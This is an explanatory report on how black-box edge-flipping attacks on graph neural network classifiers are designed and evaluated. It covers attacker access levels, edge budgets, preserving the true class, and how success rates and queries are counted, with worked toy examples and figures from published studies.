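# Black-box edge-flipping attacks on graph neural network classifiers: how they are designed and compared

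## Graph classifiers, edge flips and queries

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and each node usually has a short list of numbers called features. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and security researchers use them to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Like image classifiers, GNNs can change their answer after a small, well-chosen change to the input. For a graph, the obvious small change is to add or delete an edge. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* that an attacker can find such changes from the classifier's predictions alone, without seeing its weights. This is called a black-box attack. In each query, the attacker submits a modified graph and uses the classifier's answer to decide what to try next.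 The trained classifier under attack is called the victim, and the graph whose predicted class the attacker wants to change is called the target.

This matters in malware detection, for example, where an Android app can be represented as a call graph, with functions as nodes and calls as edges. Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Graphs*, assembled 10,057 of these graphs from apps dated 2017 to 2025, each with at least 100 nodes. Defenders favor call graphs because superficial rewriting, such as reordering instructions, can change the compiled code substantially while barely affecting the call structure. An attacker therefore has to change the structure itself. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, describe altering a malicious program's graph until the detector labels it benign. They use this example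 as motivation but ran their experiments on other kinds of graph, so they did not have to check whether the altered program would still run.

Fake-news detection is the other common example, and attacks on it have been tested experimentally. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) attacked a detector whose input is a Twitter discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. Nobody can rewrite other people's replies, so they let the attacker only create new accounts and connect them to existing ones. This cut the detector's effectiveness by a third. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) also treats such detectors as black boxes, and plans the manipulations over the network around a news item instead of linking malicious accounts to that item alone.

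The usual reason for attacking edges rather than node features is that edges are easier to change. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, where an attacker can simulate fake transactions, which are edges, but will find it harder to change a user's age, which is a node feature. The Twitter case shows that there are some edges an attacker cannot change either.

### From adjacency matrix to prediction

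A graph with n nodes can be represented by its adjacency matrix A, an n-by-n table of zeros and ones. The entry for nodes u and v is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. If edges have no direction and no node has an edge to itself, the matrix is symmetric with a zero diagonal, which leaves n(n−1)/2 free entries, one for each pair of nodes.

Most GNNs turn this table and the node features into a prediction in two phases. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) named them message passing and readout. Each node starts with its features as its vector. In one round of message passing, each node gathers its neighbours' vectors, combines them (by adding them, say), and uses the result and its own old vector to compute a new one. After k rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within k steps of it. The readout then merges all the node vectors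 into one vector for the graph, and a last layer turns that into a score for each class. The nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so the readout has to give the same result whatever order they are in.

A node classifier skips the readout. Cora, a standard dataset for node classification, is a single citation graph of 2,708 documents and 5,429 links, and the classifier assigns each document to one of seven subjects. PROTEINS, a standard dataset for graph classification, contains 1,113 separately labeled graphs that average 39 nodes.

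The two tasks pose different problems for an attacker. Cora has about 3.7 million node pairs, but a flip too far from the target document cannot affect its predicted class. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) speeds up its attack on node classifiers by discarding such pairs. A whole-graph classifier reads out every node, so an attacker cannot discard pairs based on distance. However, the attacker does not have to consider effects on other nodes' predictions, whereas in Cora a flip aimed at one document can change the predictions for others.

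Attacks often target the same few architectures. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced one of them, the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each layer roughly averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, scaling down contributions between nodes with many edges, and then applies trained weights. Kipf and Welling designed the GCN to classify nodes, so classifying whole graphs requires adding a readout.

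Xu, Hu and colleagues introduced the graph isomorphism network (GIN) in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018). GIN adds the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them and passes the sum through a small neural network. Xu and colleagues proved that no message-passing network of this type can distinguish two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot. The test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels. GIN matches the test's ability to distinguish graphs, whereas averaging does not because it discards the number of neighbours. Researchers have since designed networks that can distinguish more graphs, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the sum in routine use.

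*Graph U-Nets* (Gao and Ji, 2019) presents a model, Graph U-Net, that also shrinks the graph during processing. The model scores every node and keeps only the k highest-scoring ones; later layers can restore the graph's original shape. A GCN layer runs before each selection, so an edge flip can change which nodes are kept.

### Flipping edges after training

Flipping a node pair adds an edge between the two nodes if there is none and deletes the edge if there is one. In the adjacency matrix A, this changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, so a second flip of the same pair undoes the first. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write the resulting matrix as A ⊕ P, where P is a matrix with ones at the pairs to flip and ⊕ is exclusive-or.

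The attacks covered here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained victim whose weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before the victim learns from it. Results from one setting do not carry over to the other. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of attack on node classifiers, allowing one change per target. On the Citeseer citation graph, the attack Nettack made a GCN misclassify 28.1% of the targets by evasion and 36.4% after the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. For another attack, PR-BCD, the figures were 34.5% and 34.3%.

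### An attack small enough to check by hand

As an example, we can invent a classifier with no trained weights. Every node starts with the feature 1. In each of two rounds, every node replaces its number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The readout then adds up the final numbers. If the total is below 17, the class is A; otherwise it is B.

After the first round, each node holds its degree, the number of its neighbours. In the second round, a node of degree d passes d to each of its d neighbours, contributing d² to the total. The readout is therefore the sum of the squared degrees. For a path on four nodes, 1–2–3–4, the node values are 1, 2, 2, 1 after one round and 2, 3, 3, 2 after two, so the readout is 10. The classifier assigns class A, which is correct.

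The usual measure of how far the path is from being misclassified is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin is below zero. In this example, we can give class A a fixed score of 17 and use the total as the score of class B, so the margin is 17 minus the total and starts at 7. A tie cannot occur because the total, a sum of squared degrees, is always even and 17 is odd. The four nodes form six pairs, and the attacker may flip one.

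| Flip | Degrees of nodes 1 to 4 | Total | Margin | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 10 | 7 | A |
| Delete 1–2 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 11 | A |
| Delete 3–4 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 11 | A |
| Delete 2–3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 13 | A |
| Add 1–4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 1 | A |
| Add 1–3 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 18 | −1 | B |
| Add 2–4 | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 18 | −1 | B |

Two of the six flips succeed. They are mirror images of each other, as are the deletions of the two end edges, so the six flips produce only four different graphs. An attacker who notices the symmetry can skip two queries.

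How much the attacker learns from a query depends on what the victim returns. Suppose the attacker first deletes the middle edge and then, starting again from the path, joins the two ends. With score access, where the victim returns a score for every class, the attacker sees the margin rise from 7 to 13 in the first trial and fall from 7 to 1 in the second. The attacker then has good reason to stop deleting and try the other additions. If a second flip were allowed, it would also make sense to keep the edge 1–4 and add another, since either remaining addition would bring the total to 26. With label-only access, both queries return "A", so the attacker can rule out those two graphs but can't tell that the second came close to changing the label.

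Whether an edge flip can succeed also depends on the victim classifier. If the same classifier averaged over each node and its neighbours instead of summing, every node would keep the value 1 through both rounds. The total would be 4 for every graph in the table, and no flip could succeed. The classifier would be robust but useless, because it would give every four-node graph the same answer.

Papers report margins on different scales. If a victim model returns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, its margin is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Wan and colleagues use logarithms and the opposite sign, so their attack loss for the same output is ln 0.2 − ln 0.7, about −1.25, and their attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero. An attack that succeeds by one measure also succeeds by the other, but the sizes of the two measures are not comparable.

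### The size of the search

The attacker looks for a set of node pairs such that flipping them makes the margin negative. The set can be no larger than the edge budget, which is the number of flips allowed on one target. Checking a candidate set takes one query.

There are far too many sets of edge flips to check. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs, and 13,624,345 ways to choose three of them. At 100 nodes, the smallest size in the Android collection, there are 4,950 pairs even ignoring the direction of the calls, and about 20 billion ways to choose three. Wan and colleagues write the number of candidates as n² choose Δ, where Δ is the edge budget. This overstates the number because it counts every pair twice and includes pairs of a node with itself, but the correct number is still too large to search exhaustively.

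Flips interact, so testing each one separately and combining the best may not produce a successful attack. The tests themselves take few queries, only 435 for all single flips on the 30-node graph. In the four-node path, adding 1–3 succeeds on its own, but also deleting 2–3 produces another path, 2–1–3–4, with a total of 10 and the original margin of 7. Mu and colleagues have label-only access and cannot rank single flips by margin, which is partly why they put so much effort into finding a good starting point.

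### Doing without gradients

An attacker with the victim's weights could choose edge flips with much less work by using the gradient of the margin with respect to the adjacency matrix. This gradient estimates, for every node pair at once, how much a small change in the pair's entry would move the margin. A black-box attacker can't compute it, because backpropagating through the victim's layers requires the weights and the attacker has only the outputs.

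A tester may face the same limitation because the classifier is available only through someone else's interface. Mu and colleagues consider models on commercial platforms that charge per query, and Wan and colleagues add that making many queries raises the risk of detection.

Even an attacker who has the model's weights may be unable to compute a useful gradient. Graph U-Net keeps only the k highest-scoring nodes, which is a discrete choice. Gao and Ji multiply the kept nodes' features by a function of their scores so that training can adjust the scoring, but the selection itself still changes abruptly. Some defences also lack useful gradients. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examines one that deletes every edge between nodes with too little feature similarity, and another that replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation,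 which makes the gradients very unstable. Its advice to testers includes trying a gradient-free attack early.

Gradients are also less reliable for edge flips than for small changes to an image, because a flip is a full jump from 0 to 1. In the four-node path, for example, if the missing edge 1–3 has weight w, the total is 10 + 6w + 2w². The slope at w = 0 is 6, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a total of 16 for the full edge, which would mean the attack fails. The true total is 18. The gradient still ranks the additions correctly here, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues show cases on a real GNN where even its direction is wrong. Their attack on node classifiers, which searches without gradients, lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

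The evidence on whether gradient attacks beat random flipping on whole graphs is mixed. Wan and colleagues compared a simple gradient attack with random flipping, which could use up to 40 queries for each allowed flip. On PROTEINS, the gradient attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 71.7% to 50.6%, while random flipping reduced it to 19.5%. On IMDB-M, a dataset of film collaborations, the gradient attack did better, reducing accuracy to 39.3%, compared with 47.4% under random flipping.

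The weights are still useful to a tester who has them, since a black-box attack may fail only because it ran out of queries. Mujkanovic and colleagues regard attacks built with full knowledge of the victim as the gold standard, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. When they tailored such attacks to seven popular defences, all seven lost a large part of their reported gains.

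## Setting the attacker's access and edge budget

Before the first query, a tester must decide what the attacker can see, which node pairs the attacker may flip and how many, and how to tell whether a flip has changed the true class. Loosening any of these rules can only help the attacker, so success rates under different rules are not comparable. Published rules also differ more than they appear to. For example, on one dataset of molecules, a budget of 0.2 allows 6 flips under one definition and 86 under another.

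### What the attacker can see

Dai and colleagues ranked attackers by how much information they get from the victim. The table follows their order and adds a last row for attackers who get none.

| Access | What the attacker gets from the victim | Name in Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Everything, including weights and gradients | White-box |
| Scores | A score for every class, on each query | Practical black-box, with confidence |
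| Labels only | The predicted class, on each query | Practical black-box, label only |
| Other samples only | Answers on some graphs, but none on the target | Restricted black-box |
| No queries | Nothing | Not in their ranking |

The first three levels are nested, because an attacker can compute the scores from the weights and read off the label from the scores. The fourth level differs in which graphs the attacker may submit. An attacker who gets full scores on a thousand other graphs, but no answers on the target, is not obviously worse off than one who gets only labels on the target. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, the restricted attacker practised on one test set and then had to modify the graphs of a second set without feedback.

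A tester should therefore specify which graphs the attacker may submit and whether the victim model returns scores or only a label. Wan and colleagues let the attacker see scores for the target graph but withhold the architecture, the weights and the training data. They object to the learned attack of Dai and colleagues partly because it must query the victim many times on a separate set of graphs before it can attack. Mu and colleagues withhold the same information as Wan and colleagues and let the attacker see only the predicted label.

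The attacker also has to know the target. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows the target node's neighbours, or the whole graph if the target is a graph. This is reasonable for a malware author, who has the program, but less so for a user who sees only part of a social network.

The term "black-box" does not specify how much access the attacker has. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, uses it for an attacker who lacks the parameters and training labels but can query for scores or labels. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey, uses it for an attacker who can query only some of the samples, a setting Dai and colleagues call restricted. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) notes that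 the definition varies widely and adopts the strictest version, in which the attacker may not probe the model at all.

Later papers still use "black-box" in different ways. *Blackknife* (2026) describes a "query-free" black-box attack that uses no victim outputs, even to choose its own settings. A month later, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) used the term for an attacker with a limited number of queries. *PEANUT* (2026) calls its setting "restricted black-box", but its attack relies on the final node representations (the node vectors after the last round of message passing). An attacker with score access does not see these vectors, let alone one restricted in the sense of Dai and colleagues.

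The term "gray-box" is also used inconsistently. Ngo and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker has the training data and labels, which are enough to fit a surrogate, a model the attacker queries in place of the victim. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker knows part of the victim's parameters and structure. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) uses another term, "no-box", for attacks through a surrogate. What the victim returned, and for which graphs, is a better basis for comparing two papers than these terms.

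### Which pairs the attacker may flip

The loosest rule lets the attacker flip any node pair. Wan and colleagues use it by default, as do Mu and colleagues. When the target is a single node, a common restriction allows only pairs that include it. Wang and colleagues do this in their node experiments. On Cora, this leaves 2,707 of about 3.7 million pairs.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, also forbid deletions, because earlier studies found additions more powerful. That finding was for node classification, and it does not hold for every whole-graph dataset. On IMDB, a dataset of dense graphs and the two-class counterpart of IMDB-M, the attack of Mu and colleagues made an average of 12.03 deletions and 8.46 additions. On NCI1, a dataset of small molecules with few edges, it averaged 1.12 deletions and 12.84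 additions. An additions-only rule would have excluded most of the flips on IMDB but hardly any on NCI1.

"Within two hops" can mean two things. Wan and colleagues apply it to the two ends of a new edge, which must be at most two hops apart before the attacker joins them. This doesn't restrict deletions, since the ends of an existing edge are one hop apart. In their node classification experiments, Dai and colleagues instead measure from the target node, and let the attacker delete one edge within two hops of it. Only the first version makes sense for a whole-graph classifier, which has no target node. The first limit may not hinder the attacker much. On PROTEINS, Wan and colleagues found that it did not weaken their attack, whose flips tended to cluster anyway.

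Rewiring is more restrictive than flipping edges freely. The attacker replaces an edge between u and v with one between u and w, so the graph keeps its number of edges and u keeps its degree. Each rewiring changes two node pairs, so a budget of ten rewirings corresponds to twenty edge flips. When Wan and colleagues also required w to be within two hops of u, their success rate on PROTEINS fell slightly. *Blackknife* attacks graphs with several types of edge and requires equal numbers of deletions and additions within each type.

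For some victim classifiers, allowing the attacker only to rewire edges can guarantee that the attack fails. The classifier from the four-node example sums the squared degrees and changes its answer at 17. The path has three edges, and rewiring keeps that number fixed. Three edges on four nodes can form only a path, a star, or a triangle with one node left over. Their totals are 10, 12 and 12, all below 17, so rewiring cannot change the class, although adding a single edge can.

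The application itself may limit which edges an attacker can flip, as in the Twitter case, where nobody can remove other people's replies. A tester should list these limits as forbidden pairs before choosing any general rule.

### Keeping the true class the same

An attack is supposed to make the victim wrong. If the flips change what the graph really is, a new answer may be the right one. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, make the requirement explicit with a reference classifier, which stands in for the truth. A modified graph is adversarial only if three conditions hold:

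1. The victim and the reference agree on the original graph.
2. The reference gives the same answer for the modified graph as for the original.
3. The victim's answer changes.

They also name the opposite failure. If the reference changes its answer and the victim does not, the victim is over-robust.

Both cases can occur in the four-node example. Suppose class A means "contains no cycle". The path has no cycle, and the classifier correctly predicts A. Adding the edge 1–3 creates a triangle, and the classifier switches to B. The earlier table lists this as a successful attack, but B is correct under this definition. Adding 1–4 instead creates a four-node cycle, and the classifier still predicts A, so it is over-robust. If class A meant "connected", adding 1–3 would be a real attack.

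Dai and colleagues used a reference of this kind in their whole-graph experiments. Their target model classified random graphs by whether they had one, two or three connected components, which a simple graph traversal can determine exactly. The attacker could add an edge only within a component, and could delete an edge only if its component stayed connected. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) studies models that count small patterns such as four-cycles, where the effect of every flip on the true count is known. It also uses a stricter rule that preserves the patterns themselves, since a change can destroy one copy and create another without altering the count.

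Most real datasets have no such reference. In NCI1, for example, an edge is a chemical bond, so a flip turns the target into a different compound, which may not be chemically possible. In these cases researchers usually keep the number of flips small and assume that the true class doesn't change.

A small edge budget is a weak guarantee that the true label stays the same, because a few edges can be most of what defines a class. In their node experiments, Dai and colleagues allowed only one edge deletion, even though an exhaustive search showed that two-edge changes would cut accuracy to 60% or lower. Nodes in those graphs have few edges, so a second deletion might change the true label. On Citeseer, the average document has fewer than three links.

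Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated random graphs with two classes, in which nodes of the same class are more likely to be joined and each node's features scatter around its class average. They matched the numbers of edges per node to those in Cora. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most likely class of any node after any change and use it as the reference. They then joined each target node to nodes of the other class and counted how often its most likely class changed.

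How often added edges change a target's true class depends on how informative the node features are. In a middle case, the best possible classifier was right 68.4% of the time from features alone and 91.7% of the time with features and edges. In that case, one added edge changed the true class of 9.1% of targets, two changed 25.7%, three 46.8% and four 66.6%. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, the figure was 99.4%. When the features were so informative that the edges hardly mattered, four added edges changed the true class of only 3.4%.

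These percentages measure how often a budget contains a graph with a changed class, not how often a given attack would choose one. The experiment also concerns single nodes in synthetic graphs, and *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that extending it to real graphs is difficult. Still, the experiment is enough to reject the assumption that one to four flips are harmless by definition.

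Published comparisons that ignore changes of true class may still rank victims reliably if they use strong attacks. With strong attacks, Gosch and colleagues found the same robustness ranking whether or not they accounted for these changes, but with weak attacks the ranking could change substantially.

Another common safeguard is to check that graph statistics, such as the degree distribution, are similar before and after the attack. This does not ensure that the true class stays the same either. Gosch and colleagues note that an attacker can repeatedly pick two random edges and exchange their endpoints until the whole graph is rewired, without changing the degree distribution.

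The checks are not good at detecting attacks. Jo and colleagues tested four of them on Cora, based on degrees, clustering and the similarity of neighbours. They used an existing attack to generate four times as many candidate edges as needed, then picked the ones that disturbed each statistic least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most two percentage points. The scores stayed near zero until the attacker had changed around 5% to 12% of the edges. Attacks on a single protein graph are likely to be even harder to detect, since it has only about 39 node degrees to compare.

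There is less evidence for whole-graph classifiers on real data. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) attacks such classifiers on UPFD, a collection of fake-news graphs, and measures how well the attacks preserve meaning. It also reports that random changes were effective enough to suggest that the data are inherently fragile.

### The edge budget in numbers

The size of the budget matters a great deal if only the small number of flips keeps a graph's true class from changing. Wan and colleagues allow up to 0.03n² flips on a graph with n nodes. Mu and colleagues describe their budget as a fraction of the edges in the target graph, with a default of 0.2, but their formula divides the number of changed adjacency matrix entries by n(n−1). Each flip changes two entries, so the formula gives the number of flips as a fraction of all node pairs, including those not joined by an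 edge.

The flip counts in the table were calculated for this reference, using a graph with the average number of nodes and edges in each dataset. Wan and colleagues applied the first rule to IMDB-M, PROTEINS, COLLAB and REDDIT-MULTI-5K. Mu and colleagues applied the second to IMDB, COIL and NCI1. The remaining entries show what each rule would allow on the other datasets, and the last column gives a true share of edges for comparison.

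| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | 0.03n² | 20% of node pairs | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 13.0 | 65.9 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| IMDB | 19.8 | 96.5 | 12 | 37 | 10 |
| COIL | 21.5 | 54.2 | 14 | 44 | 5 |
| NCI1 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 27 | 86 | 3 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 72.8 | 46 | 149 | 7 |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 167 | 548 | 246 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 508.8 | 594.9 | 7,766 | 25,837 | 59 |

These figures are rough. The budgets set by the first two rules grow with the square of the number of nodes, so large graphs raise a dataset's average budget above the budget for a graph of average size.

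The rule of Wan and colleagues allows far more flips relative to the number of edges on sparse graphs than on dense ones. It allows 5 flips for 66 edges (8%) on IMDB-M, but 46 for 73 (63%) on PROTEINS. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K the budget is 13 times the number of edges, so an attacker could delete every edge and build a much denser graph. This probably helps explain why random flipping did so much more damage to the GCN on PROTEINS than on IMDB-M, even though the nominal budget was the same.

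Mu and colleagues' wording and formula for the budget differ most on NCI1, where the average graph has 32 edges. A 20% budget allows 6 flips if it is a share of the edges, as in the wording, but 86 if it is a share of the node pairs, as in the formula. The experiments must have followed the formula, because the attack made about 14 flips per graph on average. If the limit were 20% of the edges, a molecule would need 70 edges to allow that many, more than twice the average. Mu and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, but even the smallest, 0.01, allows 4 flips on the average NCI1 graph, or 13% of its edges.

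A budget of 86 flips is also too large to ensure that a molecule in NCI1 keeps its true class. Deleting all 32 edges of the average molecule and adding 32 different ones takes 64 flips. The attacker can therefore turn it into any other graph with the same atoms and number of bonds, including one whose true class is different.

The budget is a maximum, and attacks differ in how much of it they use. The average of 14 flips on NCI1 is far below 86, though it is 43% of the average number of edges. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, random search and the genetic algorithm always used the full budget, while their own attack tried more flips only after fewer had failed. Two attacks can therefore have the same budget and success rate but change the graphs by very different amounts.

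### Budgets by edges, degree and cost

Setting the budget as a share of existing edges avoids the worst of these problems. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) divides the number of changed matrix entries by the number of nonzero entries in the original matrix. Both numbers count every edge twice, so the ratio equals the number of flips as a share of existing edges. This rule can allow more flips than 0.03n². On COLLAB, where most pairs of nodes already have an edge, a budget of 10% of the edges allows 246 flips, compared with 167 under 0.03n².

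A budget set as a share of edges limits the number of flips but not where they go. Gosch and colleagues note that a 5% budget on Cora gives the attacker 263 changes to distribute freely, although most documents have only a few links. For this reason Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who set their budget as a share of the edges at the attacked nodes, also test a local constraint from earlier work. It caps the fraction by which any node's degree can rise. If the cap is half, a node with four edges can end with at most six, and a node with one edge cannot gain any.

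When this constraint applies to every node, it also limits the whole graph, because the number of edges can't grow by more than half if no degree does. By this report's calculation, the average NCI1 graph can end up with at most 16 more edges than before, and the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K graph with at most 297 more. The constraint doesn't limit deletions, so it has to be used with a total budget.

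Another reason to take degree into account is that nodes with fewer edges can be easier to attack. Fang and colleagues proved this for a simplified one-layer GCN in which all added edges do equal harm. The same number of flips is therefore a harsher test for a node with two edges than for one with twenty. Gosch and colleagues found that the same number of flips is also more likely to change the true class of a node with few edges.

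Wang and colleagues set two limits, a maximum number of flips B and a maximum total cost C. Each node pair has its own cost, which could reflect that some edges are harder to change than others. In their experiments, though, the costs are random numbers between 1 and 5. The default limits are 5 flips and a total cost of 25 for citation graphs, and 15 flips and a total cost of 75 for graphs made from images. No flip costs more than 5, so an attacker who stays within the flip limit can never exceed the cost limit, and the main results are effectively for a flip budget alone. That budget is fairly tight, since 15 flips is less than 3% of the average number of edges in either image dataset.

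The cost limit had an effect only when it was lowered. On Citeseer, for example, raising the number of flips from 4 to 6 did not help the attack when the total cost stayed at 20. A tester who knows the application can improve on the random costs by replacing them with estimates. Giving a pair a cost above C forbids flipping it, so a single list of costs can cover both forbidden and high-cost pairs.

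### Rules to copy

The following rules would suit a test of a whole-graph classifier with score access. The 5% budget is a choice, and repeating the test at 1% and 10% would show how much the results depend on it. A 5% budget allows 4 flips on an average-sized graph in PROTEINS, 4 in IMDB-M and 2 in NCI1.

- The attacker knows the target graph and its node features. The victim returns a score for every class on each query. The attacker has no weights, gradients or training data, and may not query the victim on other graphs.
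- The attacker may delete any edge, and may add an edge between two nodes that are at most two steps apart in the original graph. The tester lists any pairs that the application puts out of reach.
- The edge budget is 5% of the edges in the original graph, rounded up. Each changed pair counts once, and a pair that the attacker flips back does not count.
- No node may end with more than one and a half times its original degree, rounded up.
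- Where a rule or an expert can determine the true class, a modified graph counts as a success only if its true class is unchanged. Otherwise the tester reports changed predictions and does not call them errors.
- Alongside the success rate, the tester reports the average numbers of nodes and edges in the targets and the number of flips in each successful attack.

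## Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correctly classified targets that an attack makes the victim misclassify within the edge and query budgets. Targets that the victim already misclassifies are excluded because they need no attack. A misclassification that takes more flips than the edge budget allows counts as a failure. In the IMDB experiments of Mu and colleagues, for example, the victim is a GIN that correctly classifies 77 of the 100 test graphs, so each success adds 1/77, or 1.3 percentage points, to the ASR.

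Many papers report the victim's accuracy under attack instead. If the attacker leaves the already misclassified targets alone, the conversion is

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR),

where clean accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the unmodified graphs. The attack of Wan and colleagues reduced a GCN's accuracy on PROTEINS from 71.7% to 10.8%. The victim kept 10.8/71.7, or 15%, of its correct answers, so the ASR was about 85%.

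The drop in accuracy is a poor substitute for the ASR. The same attack lowered accuracy by about 21 points for both a GCN on REDDIT-MULTI-5K (from 45.2% to 23.7%) and Graph U-Net on PROTEINS (from 79.5% to 58.8%), but the ASRs, calculated here from those accuracies, are 47.5% and 26.0%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would be even worse. On IMDB-M, the attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 50.5% to 45.2%, an ASR of 10.5%. Counting all wrong answers would give 54.8%, and an attack that did nothing would score 49.5%.

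In node classification, all the targets share one graph, so flips left over from one attack could help or hinder the next. *Blackknife* avoids this by applying each target's flips to the original graph, recording the prediction, and undoing the flips before the next attack. The definition of success rate also needs checking. In the algorithm printed by Ngo and colleagues, a target scores 1 if the victim model still classifies it correctly, and the average is called the success rate, but their text and results use the share of targets that are misclassified.

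### What counts as one query

A query is one submission of a modified graph and the answer to it. One forward pass, or run of the network from input to output, can process several queries. For example, if a program batches 64 graphs and runs a whole-graph classifier on them once, the attacker gets 64 answers and has made 64 queries.

One forward pass of a node classifier can answer several of an attacker's queries, because message passing updates every node together. A single pass on Cora, for example, produces class scores for every document. In a two-layer GCN, a flip affects only nearby predictions, so an attacker can submit trial flips for ten widely separated targets at once and get a useful answer for each. A tester should count that submission against the query budget of each of the ten targets, and separately report the total number of submissions. If the interface returns a result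 only for the requested node, the attacker still needs ten queries.

Smaller choices about what counts as a query matter when the budget is tight. Under this definition, the answer on the unmodified graph doesn't count. Submitting the same modified graph twice counts as two queries unless the attack program reuses a stored answer. The final evaluation doesn't count if the attacker learns nothing from it. *Blackknife* submits only its finished changes for that evaluation, so its attack uses no queries.

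The number of iterations equals the number of queries only if an attack makes exactly one query per iteration, as Wang and colleagues' attack does. They compare it with ZOO, which estimates a gradient from many small trials. By their analysis, ZOO needs 2N queries per iteration on a graph of N nodes, or 5,416 on Cora. Under their default budget of 50 queries, ZOO could not finish its first iteration, and a plot that counted iterations instead of queries would not show this.

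### Queries that are easy to leave out

Some attacks first search for any misclassified graph and then improve on it. Queries made during the first search count toward the attack's total. Wan and colleagues count their initial random samples toward the query budget. In the attack of Mu and colleagues, the initial search takes an average of 175 queries per target on COIL (a computer-vision dataset), 293 on IMDB and 437 on NCI1, or 11%, 16% and 24% of the queries in the whole attack.

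Queries on targets where the attack fails also count toward the total. They often make up the largest part of it, because the attack reaches its query limit on each of these targets.

Queries spent on tuning an attack are harder to account for. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which concerns image classifiers, tuned two rival attacks by grid search. For one dataset, the listed values give 135 combinations of settings for each attack. Trying all 135 on ten images, at 1,000 queries per image, would take 1.35 million queries, and the average number of queries per target would include none of them. Leaving these queries out is reasonable if the tester tunes the attack on a separate model that an attacker could also train, but they belong in the total if the tuning uses the victim model.

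Calculations on the attacker's own computer take time but use no queries. For example, Wan and colleagues' attack evaluates up to 500 candidate graphs on its surrogate before choosing which ones to submit, and only the submitted graphs count as queries.

Training queries, such as those of the learned attack of Dai and colleagues, need a formula because many targets share them. The average cost is

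queries per target = training queries / number of targets + average queries during each attack.

Suppose an attack needs 50,000 training queries and then 10 per target. It averages 5,010 queries per target over 10 targets and 60 over 1,000. An untrained attack that needs 500 per target uses fewer queries in total for up to 102 targets and more after that. *Prior Convictions* (2018), also on images, makes the same point about attackers who train a substitute for the victim. Training a substitute tends to use more queries overall, but compares better as the number of inputs grows.

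A tester can push the first term towards zero by attacking more graphs, so the number of targets should be one a real attacker could plausibly have. If the rules forbid queries on graphs other than the target, as the example rules above do, such an attack isn't eligible.

### Averages, curves and unfinished searches

Suppose two attacks each try the same ten targets, with a cap of 1,000 queries per target. Attack A succeeds on six targets after 20 queries each. Attack B succeeds on nine after 200 each. Both use all 1,000 queries on every target where they fail.

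| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries, successes only | 20 | 200 |
| Average queries, all targets | 412 | 280 |
| Total queries per success | 687 | 311 |
| ASR at 100 queries | 60% | 0% |
| ASR at 1,000 queries | 60% | 90% |

In the first row, Attack A averages a tenth as many queries as Attack B, but only because its average excludes the four targets on which it failed. If B had stopped before succeeding on those four, its ASR would have been lower and its average query count no higher.

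Averaging over all targets fixes this but makes the result depend on the cap, because each failure counts as the full cap. With a cap of 400, the averages would be 172 for A and 220 for B, so A would look better. With a cap of 560, the averages would be equal, though neither attack has changed.

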